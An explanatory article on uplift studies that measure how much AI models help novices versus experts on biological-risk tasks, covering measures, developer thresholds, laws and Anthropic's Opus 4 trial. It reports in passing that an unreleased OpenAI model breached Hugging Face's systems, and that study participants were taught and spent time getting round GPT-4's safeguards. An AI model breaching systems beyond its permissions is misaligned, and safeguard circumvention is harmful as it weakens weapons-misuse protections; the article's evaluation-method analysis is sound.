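# Comparing Novices Who Use an AI Model with Experts Who Do Not, as a Threshold in Uplift Studies

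## What is compared with what in an uplift study?

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The model is usually a large language model, a system such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Researchers give the model to one group, withhold it from a similar group, set both the same task and compare the scores. These studies have covered programming, customer service, legal work and academic research. AI developers and governments also use them to find out whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, and much of that work concerns biology.

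The field is small. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials, which assign access to the model at random. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

Researchers disagree about the term "uplift". Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, because some studies find that people do no better with the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, lists contradictory definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word to mean the help that a model might give to bad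 actors. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants. For safety testing, the useful definition of uplift is the improvement in people's performance caused by access to a model, measured against similar people without access.

### Why the tests ask about novices, and where experts come in

The focus on novices rests on a view about why biological attacks are rare. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that hazardous information was easier to find online than the company had expected. Since bioterrorism has nevertheless been rare, OpenAI inferred that people are held back by something other than information, such as a lack of laboratory access or microbiology training. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico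 Biology Tasks*, also count specialised expertise among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. This expertise includes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States emphasise skill, noting that an untrained person who has the right information often still cannot carry out the work.

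If lack of expertise is the main obstacle, a model that supplies expertise makes the most difference to non-experts. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), by Claude's developer Anthropic, adds that standard equipment and materials have become cheaper and easier to get, so know-how is now a larger part of the remaining barrier. It also argues that a model, unlike a website, can help a person who is stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. Anthropic says it currently focuses on help to non-experts, but acknowledges that AI could add to biological risk in other ways.

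Researchers include experts in the design because a gain in score means little by itself. If novices with a model score two points higher on a ten-point marking scheme, that number alone doesn't show whether the world has become more dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. An expert baseline, the score of experts without the model on the same tasks, provides a reference point for judging the gain. If the shortage of experts has been a protection, a model that lets novices score like experts weakens it, at least for the tasks in the test. Several developers have made expert-level help a criterion in their safety policies for similar reasons.

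### The five conditions

A complete comparison would have five conditions, four with people and one without:

- novices without the model, whose average score is N;
- novices with the model, who score NM;
- experts without the model, who score E;
- experts with the model, who score EM;
- the model alone, working through the same tasks with nobody directing it.

The control group, the participants who work without the model, normally keeps ordinary internet access, because the risk lies in what the model adds to the resources that anyone already has. It is hard to allow this access while keeping participants from using other AI tools. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting safety tests, that the design leaves many choices open and that control participants may use a commercial chatbot at home after hours. Search engines now include AI-written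 summaries in their results, so Zhang and colleagues told their control group to search through a tab that leaves the summaries out. OpenAI warned control participants that any use of generative AI would disqualify them, and proctors watched the experts' screens.

Few studies include every condition. The simplest trial has only novices without the model and novices with it. OpenAI's 2024 study had all four groups of people, with novices and experts each working with and without the model. Zhang and colleagues included both groups of novices, experts without the model, and the models alone, but no experts with a model.

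### Helping novices and bringing them to expert level

Discussions of uplift tend to conflate whether the model helped novices, which is a comparison of NM with N, and whether it brought them to expert level, which is a comparison of NM with E. The two answers can differ. A model may help novices a great deal and still leave them far behind experts. On an easy task, where untrained people already do as well as specialists, novices with a useless model will match the experts.

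Some definitions combine the two. Romero-Severson and colleagues say "real uplift" occurs when an AI system raises an inexperienced person's practical skill to competence at a complex technical task. By this definition, a model that doubled novices' success but left them short of competence would produce no real uplift.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, sets one criterion for "material uplift" over public tools and another for expert-level instruction. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) When the team tested a model before its release, it met the expert-level criterion in all four domains but the material-uplift criterion in only one. The conclusion for the other three domains therefore depends on which criterion a developer treats as decisive. The expert-level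 criterion is not quite a comparison of NM with E, since specialists rated the quality of the model's instructions and no group of experts did the novices' task.

The two questions also require different evidence. In what statisticians call the potential outcomes framework, each participant has two possible scores, one with the model and one without, but researchers can observe only one. Random assignment addresses this problem. If a coin toss decides who receives the model, the two groups will tend to be alike in ability, schooling and motivation, as well as in traits nobody thought to measure. With enough participants, any sizeable difference in average score must then come from the model, and NM − N estimates the model's average effect.

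Researchers can randomly assign access to a model, but not expertise. For its study, OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly gave half of each cohort access to GPT-4, its leading model at the time, in addition to the internet. The trial therefore had two randomised comparisons, NM with N among students and EM with E among experts. The comparison of students who had the model with experts who did not was not randomised, because it runs across the two cohorts.

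Comparing novices who use a model with experts who do not also reflects every other difference between the groups. OpenAI's students were better educated and more experienced than planned. Those with GPT-4 reached the expert baseline on two of the five tasks, but OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts. Testing conditions can also differ. Zhang and colleagues set separate time limits for the two groups, giving experts 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

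The comparison with experts still has value as a description of two groups, and it is a fair description if both groups do the same tasks under the same conditions and are marked the same way. But it cannot estimate what the model caused. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template that a sound causal claim should fit: for a given population and task, assignment to AI access caused a change of a given size, compared with a stated alternative. "Novices with the model matched experts" does not fit this template, because nobody was assigned to be an expert.

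### Four measures and an invented example

Suppose researchers set a task and measure the share of people in each group who complete it. Among novices, 10% succeed without the model (N) and 30% with it (NM). Among experts, 40% succeed without the model (E) and 60% with it (EM). These invented figures support four different summaries.

| Measure | Formula | In the example | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
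| Difference | NM − N | 30 − 10 = 20 | 20 percentage points more novices succeed |
| Ratio | NM / N | 30 / 10 = 3 | Novices succeed three times as often |
| Gap closure | (NM − N) / (E − N) | 20 / 30 = 0.67 | Novices cover two thirds of the distance to experts |
| Parity | NM ≥ E | 30 is less than 40 | Novices have not reached expert level |

A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards after this result if it had promised to do so once a model doubled novices' success, or once it closed half the gap between novices and experts. Given the same result, a developer could release the model with no further safeguards if it used a parity criterion, a rule that the threshold is reached when novices with the model score at least as well as experts without it.

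Experts also improve by 20 percentage points with the model, from 40% to 60%, which is a ratio of 1.5. The novices' proportional increase is twice the experts', but both groups gain the same number of points, so novices with the model are as far behind experts with the model as they were when neither group had it. It therefore matters whether a policy compares novices with experts who lack the model, which sets the bar at 40%, or with experts who have it, which sets the bar at 60%. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many capability thresholds (the levels of model ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards) do not specify whether the people in the comparison have AI help.

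Gap closure is a convenient calculation, not an agreed standard, and other researchers report a "share of the gap closed" that means something else. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without the assistant, the more educated participants led the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores spread. When both groups had it, the lead was 0.139. The researchers conclude that AI closed about three quarters of the gap.

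In the symbols above, with the less educated as novices and the more educated as experts, Cruces and colleagues calculate 1 − (EM − NM)/(E − N), which compares the gap when both groups have AI with the gap when neither does. The formula in the table gives a very different answer for the same experiment. The less educated participants gained 1.242 standard deviations from the assistant, against an initial gap of 0.548, so they closed about 227% of it and overtook the more educated participants who worked unaided. In the invented example, the gap is 30 points both with the model and without it, so the formula of Cruces and colleagues gives zero, while the formula in the table gives two thirds. Both results are correct, so a reader who is told only what share of the gap was closed cannot know which calculation is meant.

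The numerator of the table's formula, NM − N, can come from a randomised comparison, but the denominator, E − N, cannot, because it depends on whom the researchers recruited as experts and how they tested them. The formula therefore gives the same model a lower value when the experts are stronger.

### Small denominators

Both the ratio and gap closure divide by something that can be close to zero, and both then become erratic.

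One or two people's results can change the ratio of success rates greatly while changing the difference much less. Suppose 50 novices have the model and 10 of them succeed, while 50 others work without it. If two of the control group succeed, the ratio is 5 and the difference is 16 percentage points. If one succeeds, the ratio is 10 and the difference is 18 points. If none does, the ratio is undefined and the difference is 20 points. A ratio can also be large when almost everyone fails. If the model raises novices' success rate from 0.1% to 1%, they succeed ten times as often, but 99 in 100 still fail.

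This is a practical worry, because good design lowers N. Romero-Severson and colleagues sensibly recommend tasks that very few people in the control group, or none, can complete, because a task most people manage unaided leaves no room for a model to help. The ratio is least stable on the tasks they recommend.

Published multiples also need care because some are ratios of odds. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. In the invented example, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7, so the odds ratio is about 3.9, although the plain ratio is 3. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate and give an odds-ratio interval for that figure. The accuracies they report are about 5% and a little over 17%, a plain ratio of roughly 3.5.

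Gap closure is unreliable when experts score barely higher than novices. Suppose N is 38%, NM is 42% and E is 40%. The model adds four points, so gap closure is 200%. It would be 400% if E were 39%, and minus 400% if E were 37%, even though the novices with the model would then beat the experts by more. With a small group of experts, chance easily produces differences this large in E.

Parity involves no division, so it avoids this problem, but it is nearly uninformative on such a task because novices score within two points of the experts even without a model. It also compares only averages, so it doesn't account for chance unless researchers add a non-inferiority test, which checks whether one group is worse than another by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Whichever measure a study emphasizes, readers need the values of N, NM and E to see whether it rests on a real gap.

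## Where do developers and laws draw the line?

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test models for and what they will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic reviewed the published frameworks in July 2025 and found that every one mentions biological risk. Several laws and government texts use similar language. All these documents treat a model as dangerous when it gives people too much help, but they differ on who those people are, how much help is too much, and what the help is compared with.

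### Company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Assistance is counterfactual only if the novice could not have got it with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model.

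A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat with no human involved when connected to the right tools and equipment. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework covers help to novices under High and help to experts under Critical, but neither definition compares novices with experts.

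Using a fixed year as the baseline stops the standard from drifting. If OpenAI compared each new model with whatever was available on its release date, the baseline would include earlier models, and a series of small improvements could help novices a great deal without any one model giving "meaningful" help. But nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Trials today compare the model with better tools than the policy specifies, so they will tend to understate the help OpenAI says it is concerned about.

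OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It would first have to conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level in cybersecurity. The High and Critical thresholds stayed in use that autumn. In September, OpenAI assessed Astra against Critical conditions for cybersecurity that were worded almost the same as in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the testing report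 it published with its next models in November, has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which until 2026 linked capability thresholds to sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the policy then required ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. This threshold was called CBRN-3. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, and its baseline is the tools of 2023. The ASL-4 threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, for example in designing new weapons.

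In 2026 Anthropic introduced two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 still focuses on people with basic technical backgrounds and covers significant help with known kinds of weapons. CB-2 covers significant help to better-resourced teams with expert members, who might produce novel weapons capable of far greater damage.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes the people of concern by their resources rather than their education. A model reaches the framework's threshold for CBRN weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause severe additional expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so the threshold depends on both how bad an attack would be and how likely it is to succeed.

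Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from 2025, combines three conditions: the model must offer expert-level, interactive instruction, this instruction must provide material uplift beyond public tools, and it must enable a non-expert in the subject to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Gupta and colleagues' two criteria correspond to the first two.

### Laws and government texts

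Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports from companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". A model could qualify by substantially lowering "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, refers to experts instead. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The statute doesn't define "expert-level". It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own thresholds, so their wording now has some legal weight.

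The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors who want CBRN weapons, or significantly increases the impact those actors could achieve. This requirement covers both novices and experts. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, but they choose the boundaries themselves.

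The policies and laws describe help with biological weapons as "meaningful", "significant", "substantial" or "material", without defining these words. Several of them contain precise numbers, but for things other than the amount of help. SB 53 counts casualties and dollars, and both it and the executive order use 10^26 computing operations in training as a cut-off for certain duties. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also gives a number for an ability when it has a convenient unit. One sign of Critical capability in AI self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

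### Four kinds of rule

Developers have to turn this wording into tests with a pass mark. Between them, the texts and the tests contain four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | A model crosses the line when | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative uplift | people do better with the model than without it by a certain amount | NM with N |
| Parity with experts | novices with the model score at least as well as experts without it | NM with E |
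| Absolute level of success | people with the model, or the model alone, succeed at a certain rate | a score with a fixed figure |
| Expert judgement | specialists or company officials conclude from all the evidence that the risk is too high | none fixed in advance |

The policies and laws most often use relative uplift as the threshold. OpenAI's "counterfactual assistance", Google DeepMind's "uplift" and the lowered barriers in the executive order and the EU code all describe a change from what people could do before.

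None of the texts sets its threshold strictly at the point where novices with a model match experts without one. SB 53 and Amazon's framework come closest with "expert-level", but that phrase describes the quality of the model's help, and a novice who receives expert-level instruction may still perform much worse than an expert. Developers have instead introduced parity through their tests. For one set of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic tested the model alone as a proxy for an "uplifted novice" and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions.

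The policies set absolute rules where they describe a finished result. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that can complete the full process alone, and Amazon's framework requires that the non-expert succeed "reliably". Some of Anthropic's tests have numerical cutoffs. In two long virology tasks that the model performed alone, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as evidence that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards and a score above 80% as evidence that it did. Scores in between called for further evaluation.

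OpenAI's High threshold requires counterfactual assistance, which is relative, but also requires that this assistance "enables" novices to create a threat, which sounds absolute. A model can multiply novices' chances of success while almost all of them still fail, and the framework gives no success rate that would count as enabling them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, also describes it as unclear what capability the High threshold for biology and chemistry refers to.

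The final decision usually rests on expert judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores it chooses beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend treating the threshold as crossed, recommend no further action, or ask for more research, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. OpenAI describes the final determination as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's framework gives no values for the indicative thresholds in biology.

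This flexibility makes sense because a test may be flawed, or a model may do well on one that has little to do with the danger. OpenAI also regards any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do, because users may later find better ways to work with it. But outsiders cannot check a judgement the way they can check a number. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 conclusion that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry. He doubts that they deserve the Critical label but is not confident that they don't.

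### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic reported the clearest example of a numerical line for human uplift with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its trial measured how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group used basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, with extended reasoning and research tools.

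Anthropic recruited the participants through the outside firms SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme covering the key steps. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't explain how it assigned people to groups. Of the five conditions, the trial measured N and NM. No experts took part, so the trial could test a rule about relative uplift but not a parity criterion.

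| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had two thresholds for the ratio. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk at acceptable levels, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic attributes both thresholds to its "threat analysis". It says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that it keeps some CBRN thresholds and results confidential. It doesn't show how it calculated either threshold, so readers can't tell why the lower one is 2.8 or how much it would change under different assumptions.

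The lines also don't match the quantity that Anthropic compared with them. The threat analysis concerned real-world risk, where a would-be attacker also needs materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is a much weaker proxy, and says it used a similar line for the trial to be conservative. Presumably, it reasoned that a model can improve a plan more easily than it can improve an attack, so a modest ratio for plans implies a smaller one for attacks.

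But marks for a plan can't be read as probabilities of success. Although a plan with 63% of the marks is better than one with 25%, its author is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to succeed. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, including the plans written with Opus 4. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of critical failures, every group would have scored zero and the ratio would have been undefined. The marks still contain useful information, since Anthropic later reported that participants with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

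The marking scheme also affects the ratio. Deloitte revised the scheme between rounds of testing, and Anthropic reports a ratio of 1.53 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the revised version. A fixed threshold such as 2.8 keeps the same meaning only if the scheme and the control group's average stay roughly the same.

The control group scored too high for any model in this trial to reach the upper line, the 5-times ratio that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. A perfect plan scores 100%, so with a control average of 25% the highest possible ratio is 4. Anthropic offers "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative, without defining it. If it means the difference between the two average scores, the highest possible value in this trial was 0.75, which also falls short. The trial could still help to show that a model was safe enough.

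### How uncertain is the ratio?

Anthropic doesn't define the figures after the ± signs. They might be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores vary around the average, or standard errors, which estimate how far the average might be off by chance. They might also be 95% margins of error, which are about twice the standard error. Which measure Anthropic used matters a great deal with groups this small.

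A rough calculation shows how much. Let s₁ be the standard error of the Opus 4 group's average and s₀ that of the control group's. The ratio R = NM/N then has an approximate standard error, on a logarithmic scale, of

√[(s₁/NM)² + (s₀/N)²].

If each group had nine people and ±13 is a standard deviation, each average has a standard error of 13/√9, or about 4.3 percentage points. The formula then gives √[(4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)²], or about 0.19. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2.53 by e^(1.96 × 0.19), or about 1.44, gives the two ends of a 95% range. The same method works for the other two readings.

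| If ±13 is | Standard error of each average | Approximate 95% range for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| a standard deviation | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| a 95% margin of error | 6.6 points | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| a standard error | 13 points | 0.8 to 7.6 |

The standard-error reading is unlikely because it would imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 39 points. In a group averaging 25%, nearly everyone would then have scored close to zero or close to full marks. The other two readings are plausible. The formula is only approximate for groups of nine, and the true ranges are probably somewhat wider.

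On either plausible reading, the trial gives good evidence that Opus 4 helped, provided the groups were alike to begin with. The difference of 38 points is at least four times its standard error. The trial gives much weaker evidence that the true ratio was below the 2.8 line, because 2.8 lies well inside both ranges.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is the denominator. The ratio would have reached 2.8 if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a change that one of its nine members could have caused by scoring about 23 points lower. With the control average unchanged, the Opus 4 group would have needed to average 70%, which is 63 more points in total across its nine members. A developer that wants to know whether a model is above or below such a line gains more from enlarging the control group than from enlarging the group with the model.

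### Stronger safeguards without a firm finding

Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards even though its ratio of 2.53 was below 2.8, the level that the company had called acceptable. Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It released Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70, under the less demanding ASL-2.

The decision makes sense given how Anthropic divides its tests. A model that falls short of the low bar in a rule-out test is probably not dangerous at that level, while one that clears the high bar in a rule-in test probably is. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually involve trials with people and are harder to run. A model can fall between the two bars, neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. A policy needs a default for that case, and Anthropic's was to add the safeguards.

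The statistics give this choice some support. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the same rough calculation puts the upper end of the range at about 2.5 for Sonnet 4, below the 2.8 line, and at 3.6 for Opus 4. A rule requiring the whole range to fall below 2.8 would have separated the two models as Anthropic did. But if the figures are 95% margins of error, Sonnet 4's range extends to about 3.0 and neither model passes. Anthropic doesn't say it used such a rule. It does note that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one.

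On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 when Anthropic allowed it five attempts. The first score is above the 80% threshold for ruling in ASL-3, and the second is in the range that calls for further evaluation. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte probed the models for three days and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. They also found critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Opus 4 beat the experts on only 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold.

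Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, so it too fell in the middle zone on both. Anthropic still judged that it did not need ASL-3, partly because the specialists found it similar to the previous model. Anthropic considered the numerical thresholds in these decisions but did not decide by them alone. A research team wrote a report on each model's capabilities, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

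The case for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that leaving out safeguards Opus 4 needed might let someone get help with a weapon, while adding safeguards it did not need would cost Anthropic money and block some legitimate questions. Anthropic limited both the expense and the blocking by making the safeguards narrow. It says automated classifiers monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a small class of potentially harmful biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear information.

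The argument against this is that the line loses its meaning if a result on the safe side can still trigger safeguards. Outsiders could not have predicted from the published figures that 2.53 would be too close to 2.8, and they cannot say whether 2.3 would have been. A company under commercial pressure could also use the same discretion to decide that a result slightly above its line was too uncertain to act on.

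OpenAI soon reasoned similarly. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI later made firmer statements, reporting for example that its evaluations of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model specialised in biology, met the High threshold and fell below Critical.

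### What changed in 2026

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies less on numerical thresholds than earlier versions did. Under those versions, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place when a model reached a capability threshold, and it had pledged to pause if it could not provide them. Version 3 dropped that unconditional pledge. It relies instead on Risk Reports, which give Anthropic's overall assessment of the danger from its models, and on published plans for improving its safeguards.

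CB-1 and CB-2 still describe levels of ability that concern Anthropic. But a ratio from a trial is now mainly evidence in a written argument about risk, alongside the model's other results, the strength of its safeguards and the likely behaviour of attackers. This is closer to how Anthropic decided about Opus 4. The argument is also harder to check, because a reader has to assess the whole report instead of comparing two figures.

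The people in the trials are changing as well. Once a developer accepts that a model may help novices with known weapons and applies safeguards on that basis, another trial with novices is unlikely to change its decision. The open question under CB-2 is how much a model adds to the abilities of people with training, and Anthropic has since run trials with trained biologists. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a comparable move towards overall assessment. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, it considers whether all the protections together are enough for the model's capabilities and the access the model will have.

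## Who counts as a novice, and who as an expert?

Safety policies describe novices in a phrase, but a research team has to choose particular people to recruit. More capable novices raise NM and stronger experts raise E, so under a parity criterion the same model could cross the threshold with one pair of groups and fall short of it with another.

### Who the novices were

For its 2024 study, OpenAI recruited students who had taken at least one university course in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Zhang and colleagues defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied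 on participants' own reports of their backgrounds. They recruited one group for sets of written questions and another for computer tasks that required programming.

| Study | Rule for novices | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least one university biology course | 50 people with a median age of 25 |
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience | 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates; 50% from biological fields, 32% from other sciences and engineering, 18% from the humanities and elsewhere |
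| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments | 10 people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | The same | 47 people with STEM backgrounds who could program in Python |

OpenAI's rule sets a minimum amount of biology education, while Active Site's sets a maximum amount of laboratory experience. A minimum doesn't exclude people who know a great deal, which may be why OpenAI's students were more advanced than it had intended. Active Site's maximum still admits a third-year biology student who has attended many lectures but done little laboratory work. Half of Active Site's participants came from biological fields, although 84% of all participants scored 10 or below on a 30-point survey of biology experience.

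Labels for whole groups can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues call the ten people who answered written questions "non-STEM". Most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, but one was working towards a bachelor's degree in computer science, another had studied computer networking, and a third was taking a master's degree in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience.

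Most of these ten people had less scientific training than the novices that company policies describe. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background was an undergraduate STEM degree. If film and English graduates with a model match experts, science graduates with the same model probably would too. But science graduates might still succeed if the film and English graduates fall short, so that result gives little reassurance about the people the policy describes.

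The number of people matters separately from the number of answers. The ten participants worked through 60 questions from a virology test, with two people on each question, as well as questions from several other sets. More questions would give a better estimate of how these ten people perform, but would not show how ten other novices would do.

None of the studies drew its novices at random from a wider population. Paskov and colleagues found that most uplift studies rely on convenience samples, which researchers gather through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches. Active Site advertised around Boston, including at universities and community events, for people who could spend four hours a day in a laboratory, five days a week, for eight weeks. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check. Such screening is sensible when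 tasks concern biological weapons, but it makes the participants less like the people whose abilities the study is meant to estimate.

### Ability, programming and practice with models

Two people who know equally little biology can differ in general ability. Hong and colleagues tested participants' nonverbal reasoning and their success at growing cells in the laboratory. Among participants without a model, better reasoning was associated with more success (odds ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). The odds ratio was similar among those with a model (1.84), but the interval of 0.94 to 3.62 included 1, which would mean no association. The researchers found no sign that the model helped stronger reasoners more or less than weaker ones.

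If that pattern holds elsewhere, recruiting more capable novices raises both N and NM, so the effect of the model might look much the same. But NM would rise relative to E, which would not change. A developer could therefore bring novices closer to parity with experts by advertising at a more selective university, without changing the model.

Zhang and colleagues controlled for ability differently, by having each of the ten people who answered written questions alternate between having models and not having them. The same people contributed to both N and NM, so a difference in talent between two groups could not be mistaken for uplift. The experts were different people, so this design does not control for ability when novices are compared with them.

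Programming skill is another trait that a biology-based definition doesn't specify. The 47 participants in the computer tasks were novices in biology, but they already knew Python. Their results apply to people who can program and want help with biology, a much smaller population than people who lack biological training. A model might help a non-programmer more, by writing the code, or less, if that person couldn't tell why the code had failed. The study can't show which, because programming skill varied little within each of its two groups, and the groups did different tasks.

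Practice with AI models also varied. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day outside the study, while very few of its experts did. OpenAI found no effect of this experience on accuracy, but the groups were too small for firm conclusions. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had previously evaluated language models or worked on prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that a model answers well. The people answering written questions also had two months to improve.

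Researchers can narrow these differences through training. OpenAI taught participants how to question a model, how models go wrong and how people commonly get round their safeguards. Active Site gave everyone a four-hour course in using language models before assigning them to groups. Even so, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that earlier experience with models changed how much the models helped. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells either, but the odds ratio of 1.39 had an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes both a substantial benefit and some harm.

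Paskov and colleagues classify users' AI literacy as a problem that earlier kinds of trial also faced, but that the usual remedies don't adequately address. People's skill with models changes as the models change, so a representative novice from 2025 may be a poor guide to novices two years later. Trained participants seem the better choice for a safety threshold, since a person intent on causing harm has reason to learn to use the tool. But a study that trains its novices measures the combined effect of the model and the training, so its report should describe the training.

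In OpenAI's study, the students' scores also partly reflect how well they got round the model's safeguards, which the experts did not need to do. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. By one count, about 10% of student conversations included a refusal or a technical error that looked like one, compared with about 1% of expert conversations. The students spent a significant amount of time trying to get round the safeguards.

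### Who stands in for the experts

OpenAI required its experts to have a doctorate and professional experience in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological material. These requirements guarantee training in biology, but a biologist may have spent twenty years on questions barely related to the study's tasks. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report that compares a model with experts should therefore name the experts' fields as well as their qualifications.

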